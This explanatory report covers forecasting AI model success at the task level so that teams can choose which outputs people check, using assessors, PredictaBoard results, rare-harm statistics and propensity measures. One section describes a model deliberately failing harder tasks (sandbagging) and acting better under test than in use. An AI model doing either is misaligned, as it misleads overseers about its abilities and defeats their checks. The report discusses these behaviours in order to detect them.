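| Accepted unchecked | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| Sent to a person | 400 | 230 | 170 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

When the team uses the forecasts to choose which 400 tasks to check, it misses 30 of the 200 errors. If it chose 400 tasks at random, it would find about 80 errors and miss about 120, so using the forecasts reduces the number of missed errors by about three-quarters.

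These figures hold only if reviewers catch every error in their pile. If they miss a fifth of those 170 errors, another 34 get through, more than the unchecked pile contains. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites research warning that putting a person in the loop can create a "false sense of security".

Suppose an update to the model lowers its success on the accepted tasks from 95% to 90%. The unseen errors double to 60. The team may not notice, because the same update could improve the model on the 400 reviewed tasks. If successes there rise from 230 to 310, the overall success rate goes up from 80% to 85%. Reviewers would see far fewer errors and might conclude that the team could check less.

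To detect the problem, people also have to check a random sample of the accepted answers. In a sample of 200, they should find about 10 errors before the update and 20 after it. An alarm set at 16 errors would go off by mistake about 4% of the time and catch the change about 86% of the time. The team should send more tasks to people until the assessor is recalibrated or retrained.

### Accuracy-rejection curves

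The team could have chosen a threshold other than 95%, and an *accuracy-rejection curve* shows the result of each choice. The horizontal axis is the share of tasks the team rejects, meaning it does not accept the model's answer unchecked, and the vertical axis is the model's accuracy on the rest. For the 1,000 tasks, the curve starts at 80% accuracy with no rejections and reaches 95% when the team rejects 40% of them. If the forecasts were useless, the curve would stay at about 80%.

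*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores a model and its assessor as a pair. Its main measure is the *predictably valid region*, the largest share of tasks that a user can accept while keeping errors within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{PVR}_\varepsilon = \max_t \frac{|A_t|}{n} \quad \text{with an error rate in } A_t \text{ of at most } \varepsilon$$

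Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $A_t$ is the set of tasks with a forecast of at least $t$. In the example, the region at 5% tolerance is 60%.

A less accurate model can have a larger region than a more accurate one. The PredictaBoard website gives an imaginary example in which system A is less accurate overall than system B. At a tolerance of 20%, a user can accept 80% of A's answers but only 60% of B's, because A's assessor is better at identifying the system's failures.

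The researchers paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, for a total of 492 pairs. The assessors were standard classifiers that used word counts or text embeddings. The researchers trained them on one part of MMLU-Pro and tested them on another. They then tested the same assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that earlier language models had found difficult. The table gives the largest region that any pair achieved.

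| Error tolerance | MMLU-Pro (familiar) | BIG-Bench Hard (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 49% |
| 10% | 22% | 4% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% |

At a tolerance of 20% the results look useful, but at 5% people would have to check nearly everything. The best pair also changes with the tolerance, so a team should compare pairs at the tolerance it needs. The pair with a region of 22% at a tolerance of 10% had a region of zero at 5%.

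The columns differ partly because they cover different models. All the best results on MMLU-Pro belong to versions of GPT-4o, which had no results on BIG-Bench Hard. A fairer comparison at 5% tolerance leaves out GPT-4o. Among the remaining pairs, the best published region was 3% on MMLU-Pro and zero on BIG-Bench Hard.

Even these small regions are optimistic, because the measure uses the best threshold found after the test answers are known, whereas a real user has to choose it beforehand. Each entry in the table is also the best of hundreds of pairs, so some of the results are probably due partly to luck. If a region contained 100 questions with five errors, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%.

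### How good the assessor has to be

Only a few of the 492 pairs had an AUROC near 0.7, and most were close to guessing. Better assessors exist, and the next table shows estimates of how much they would help. These estimates assume 1,000 tasks, an 80% success rate, and forecasts that follow bell curves of equal width for successes and failures.

| AUROC | Tasks a team can accept with 5% errors |
|---|---|
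| 0.70 | about 80 |
| 0.75 | about 220 |
| 0.84 | about 510 |
| 0.87 | about 600 |

Accepting 600 tasks in the example therefore requires an AUROC of about 0.87. Predictions from Zhou and colleagues' demand features had an average AUROC of 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.75 on held-out benchmarks, and 0.70 on held-out benchmarks for reasoning models. A team using a reasoning model on unfamiliar work would have to check more than 900 of the 1,000 tasks to stay within the 5% limit.

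The bell curves are a simplification, but they fit the published results well. For a model with 75% accuracy, like GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, and an assessor with an AUROC of 0.70, the curves predict regions of 82%, 24% and 3% at the three tolerances. The best pairs achieved 85%, 22% and 5%.

The models in *PredictaBoard* are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones make fewer mistakes on these benchmarks, which enlarges the region even if the assessors are no better. A model with 92% accuracy has a region of 100% at a tolerance of 10%, because a user can accept every answer and still see only 8% errors. Testers have to set the tolerance below the model's error rate to learn whether an assessor contributes anything.

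### Rare severe failures

A harm that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would appear on average about 1.6 times in a collection of 16,000, roughly the size of ADeLe, and has a 20% chance of not appearing at all. One or two examples are too few for an assessor to learn what leads to the harm, or for testers to check whether it has.

If testers run 16,000 tasks and none causes harm, they can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about one in 5,300. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 tasks without harm. Even then, a service that handles a million tasks a day could still cause harm up to 100 times a day. The result also applies only to tasks like the ones tested.

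The usual measures of accuracy don't reveal this problem. A predictor that always forecasts "no harm" has a Brier score of 0.0001 and almost perfect calibration, but never gives a warning. ADeLe's results also record only whether an answer was right, so an assessor trained on them would give a wrong date the same weight as a dangerous dose of medicine.

A good predictor of rare harm still creates a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million tasks, 100 of them harmful, it would flag 90 harmful tasks and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 100 flagged tasks would be harmful, and the predictor would miss ten harmful tasks.

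Testers can collect more examples by writing prompts likely to cause the harm. Those examples show how the harm comes about and can help train a predictor. They don't show how often it happens in ordinary use, so a predictor trained on them must be recalibrated before its output can be read as a probability.

### When a model fails on purpose

All the methods for measuring ability assume that a model tries to succeed. If it fails on purpose, its measured ability will be too low. In the section on ability profiles, the invented model's measured ability fell from 4 to about 2.5 when it left half the questions unanswered. Deliberately failing half of them would have the same effect.

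Selective failure would be harder to notice. A model that answers everything up to level 3 and deliberately fails everything above it would have a measured ability of about 3.5. Its success curve would be steep and regular, which testers normally take as a sign of a good measurement. The demand ratings would still be correct, but testers could not tell from them why the model failed.

An assessor trained on these results would predict failure on tasks that the model can do. In everyday work, this mainly leads to unnecessary checking. The error is more serious if somebody uses the profile to judge whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, because a low score is then falsely reassuring. Testers should treat a low score as evidence only of what the model did in the test, and look for conditions in which it does better.

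A model can also perform better in tests than in use. Its assessor would then be overconfident, and more of the accepted answers would be wrong. Random checks of accepted answers would reveal this if the model behaves the same whether or not someone will check.

### How well people forecast

Without an assessor, people rely on their own sense of what a model can do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of students who use a chatbot for homework and try to learn where it tends to fail. They hand in its mistakes if they trust it too much and waste time on correct answers if they trust it too little.

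An assessor does not remove this risk. In the worked example, 19 of every 20 accepted answers are right, so a user who checks a few of them will probably see no errors and may stop checking. A displayed forecast of 95% could have the same effect. People may also apply the forecast to tasks unlike those on which the team tested it.

Most research on people's forecasts concerns older models. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is an online game in which players predict how well GPT-4 will do on various questions. It lets people test their confidence, but Carlini warns that the questions are about GPT-4 as it was at launch and that newer models probably behave differently.

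*PredictaBoard* lists the game among studies of people as predictors, along with a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues. That study examined how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it can answer another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the tasks people chose to give them, because people's expectations did not match the models' strengths.

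*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* the same year, found that larger models still failed on some tasks that people consider easy, so there was no level of difficulty below which users could safely stop checking. The paper tested the models of that time and does not show how often the models of late 2026 fail on easy tasks. But its result explains why "the task looks easy" is a poor rule for skipping a check unless somebody has tested the rule on the model in question.

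More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before they tried it. Every model overestimated its success rate, so someone who accepted every answer with a self-reported chance above 95% would probably accept too many. The researchers left out models that reason at length, or switched their reasoning off, because a model could otherwise solve the task while reasoning, before it gave its forecast.

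Prunty and colleagues argue that employees are badly placed to predict how an AI system will perform, but well placed to say what their own work requires. They therefore suggest asking employees to describe those requirements, which also change more slowly than the models do.

### What a model tends to do

An AI model can also answer wrongly because of its propensities rather than a lack of ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a two-sided logistic model that multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only if the propensity is within the range that suits the task.

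The width of that range varies. Suppose a system prefers red objects to blue ones and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100, a slight preference for red is enough to cause a mistake when the blue pot holds $101, but it takes a strong preference when the blue pot holds $200. An unbiased system should choose correctly every time in both cases.

Multiplying two ordinary curves does not give that result, because a narrow range would lower even the best possible success rate. The researchers correct this by making the curves steeper when the range is narrow and then scaling them so that the peak is 100%:

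$$a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\sigma(a'r)^2}$$

Here $r$ is half the width of the range, $a$ the original steepness, $a'$ the corrected steepness and $A$ the scaling factor. For example, if one task has limits of −2 and 4, another has limits of −0.5 and 0.5, and both have $a = 1$, a model with a propensity of 0 has a 97% chance of success on the first task and 100% on the second. A model with a propensity of 1 has a 100% chance on the first and only 3% on the second. If a task has no upper limit, the falling curve disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model for abilities.

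The researchers measured four propensities, with about 250 questions for each: preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, introversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to give opinions beyond one's knowledge. They instructed models to lean one way or the other, on a scale from −3 to +3, and in most cases the correlation between the instructed and measured levels was 0.9 or more. The correlation was weaker for some models, and for one Nemotron model it was only 0.12 for introversion.

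Models also differed when given no instruction. On the risk scale, where negative scores mean risk-seeking, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 and GPT-4o scored −1.34, while Llama 3.3 scored 0.78. Two models with similar abilities could therefore need different checks on a task that involves risk.

According to the researchers, a model told to be very cautious about its knowledge may withhold correct answers. An ability profile based on its answers would then be too low, even though the model had not lost any knowledge.

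### How much propensities improve forecasts

The researchers next tested whether rating a question's propensity limits helps predict success. They used 360 questions, each with a short text. Half of the texts contained the answer, and for the other half the right response was to say the question was unanswerable. One set of assessors used ADeLe's 18 demand levels, and the others added propensity ratings.

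Adding the ratings for ultracrepidarianism raised AUROC by an average of 0.016 to 0.019, depending on how the researchers had instructed the models. The paper describes the usual gain as 0.02 or 0.03, which is slightly higher than these averages. Adding the other three propensities made no consistent difference, which is reasonable because the questions did not involve colours or parties.

They repeated the comparison on six ordinary benchmarks from ADeLe, which nobody had designed to test propensities.

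| Test | Average gain in AUROC | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar benchmarks | 0.0015 | 8 of 12 |
| Held-out benchmarks | 0.019 | 10 of 12 |

The first gain is small enough that it could be due to chance. The second probably isn't ($p$ = 0.007), but with it the assessor correctly orders only about two more pairs of tasks in every 100. The study also doesn't test whether any three new ratings would have helped as much. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents, long tasks and social situations, but have not yet tested these.

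### A battery of 28 propensities

Four propensities are too few to describe how a system behaves at work. In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues released rubrics and questions for 28 in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. The 28 propensities include risk aversion, need for power, conscientiousness, cooperativeness, altruism, Machiavellianism and ten values, such as tradition and security.

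GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 questions. In one of the rubric's examples for cooperativeness, an AI anaesthesiologist can either send a patient's heart rate to an AI surgeon or refuse in order to stay independent. If it refuses, the patient dies, so only an extreme aversion to cooperating would lead to the wrong choice. Other questions have lower stakes, so a milder bias is enough to cause a mistake.

Each question came with a label for the range of propensities that should lead to the right answer. GPT-5.1 rated the questions without seeing the labels. Its range matched the label exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both ends were within one level of the label's for 83.2%.

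This agreement gives little reason to think that GPT-5.1 can tell a mild bias from a strong one. There are only six possible labels. Three start at −3 and end at 0, +1 or +2, and the other three are their mirror images. A rater who recognised only the direction of the bias, and always picked the middle label for that direction, would match a third of the labels exactly and be within one level on all of them. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on both measures.

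Agreement also varied between propensities. For cooperativeness, 62.1% of the ranges matched exactly, compared with 6.2% for psychopathy. For universalism, only 54.4% were within one level. The number of questions ranged from 48 for conformity to 420 for half of the propensities.

Romero and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent ground truth to check the labels against, because the same rubrics guided both the writing and the rating of the questions. They also did not use the battery to measure any AI system. Other researchers can use it in their own work, but nobody can yet use it to decide which of a model's answers need checking.

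### Matching models to jobs

An organisation often starts deciding what people must check when it chooses which work to give to AI. Prunty and colleagues combined the ability profiles of their six models with a survey of what jobs require.

They kept answers from 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehouses to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they designed an imaginary "robot helper" by choosing the five abilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them. The researchers averaged these points and turned them into weights $w_k$ that add up to 1. A model's suitability for an activity is then

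$$\log S = \sum_k w_k\, c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the model's estimated ability on dimension $k$. Suppose an activity has a weight of 0.5 for knowledge, 0.3 for planning and 0.2 for social cognition. With the six models' average abilities of 5.59, 1.99 and 4.08, the suitability score is 4.2.

The weights in this score measure how important an ability is, not how much of it the work demands, so the score is not a probability of success. Planning could have a weight of 0.3 both in organising a team lunch and in moving a factory, and a model would get the same score for both. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose what to try first, then running a pilot.

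The ranking of the models changed little from one activity to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, with scores of about 4.1 to 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash was usually second, with about 3.3 to 4.1. The other four ranged from about 1.7 to 3.4. Employees gave weight to planning, memory and language in nearly every activity, so the same models did well throughout. An organisation that only wanted to choose between these six models could have picked the strongest one without the survey.

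The survey is more useful for choosing between activities. In a case study of one company with 35 respondents, communicating and researching were the clearest opportunities for AI. Problem solving and computer use were also important to the employees, but the models were less suited to them. The researchers set the cutoff for suitability at the median activity, so about half the activities count as suitable however good or bad the models are.

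The employees may also have left out abilities that people use without noticing. They seldom chose metacognition, which includes knowing what one doesn't know, but a model without it will make confident mistakes that are hard to catch. The profiles cover only models without tools or scaffolds. The researchers also have not compared the scores with results from real deployments, so it is unknown whether models make fewer mistakes on activities with higher scores.

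### Use in practice

It is unclear whether any AI laboratory, outside evaluator or regulator uses such task-level forecasts to decide which outputs people must check. A company could be doing so without publishing it.

Some AI providers use related predictors. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of content moderation that rejects a prompt when the output is predicted to break the provider's safety rules, and cites documents on OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta systems. These filters predict whether an output will be unsafe, so a wrong answer can still pass them. The commercial routers described in the previous section also use estimates of how well a model will do, but they use them to choose between models rather than to decide when to involve a person.

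Governments and companies have taken part in the research. An employee of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology co-wrote the workplace report, and the consultancy Accenture supported the project. The US defence research agency DARPA helped fund *PredictaBoard*, and OpenAI provided computing support. Romero and colleagues cite the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a source that suggests considering propensities. None of this shows that an institution relies on the forecasts when it decides what to check.

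An organisation that relied on predictions to decide what people must check could show how well they work by publishing its error tolerance, the share of tasks it accepts unchecked, and the errors it finds in random samples of those tasks after each model update.
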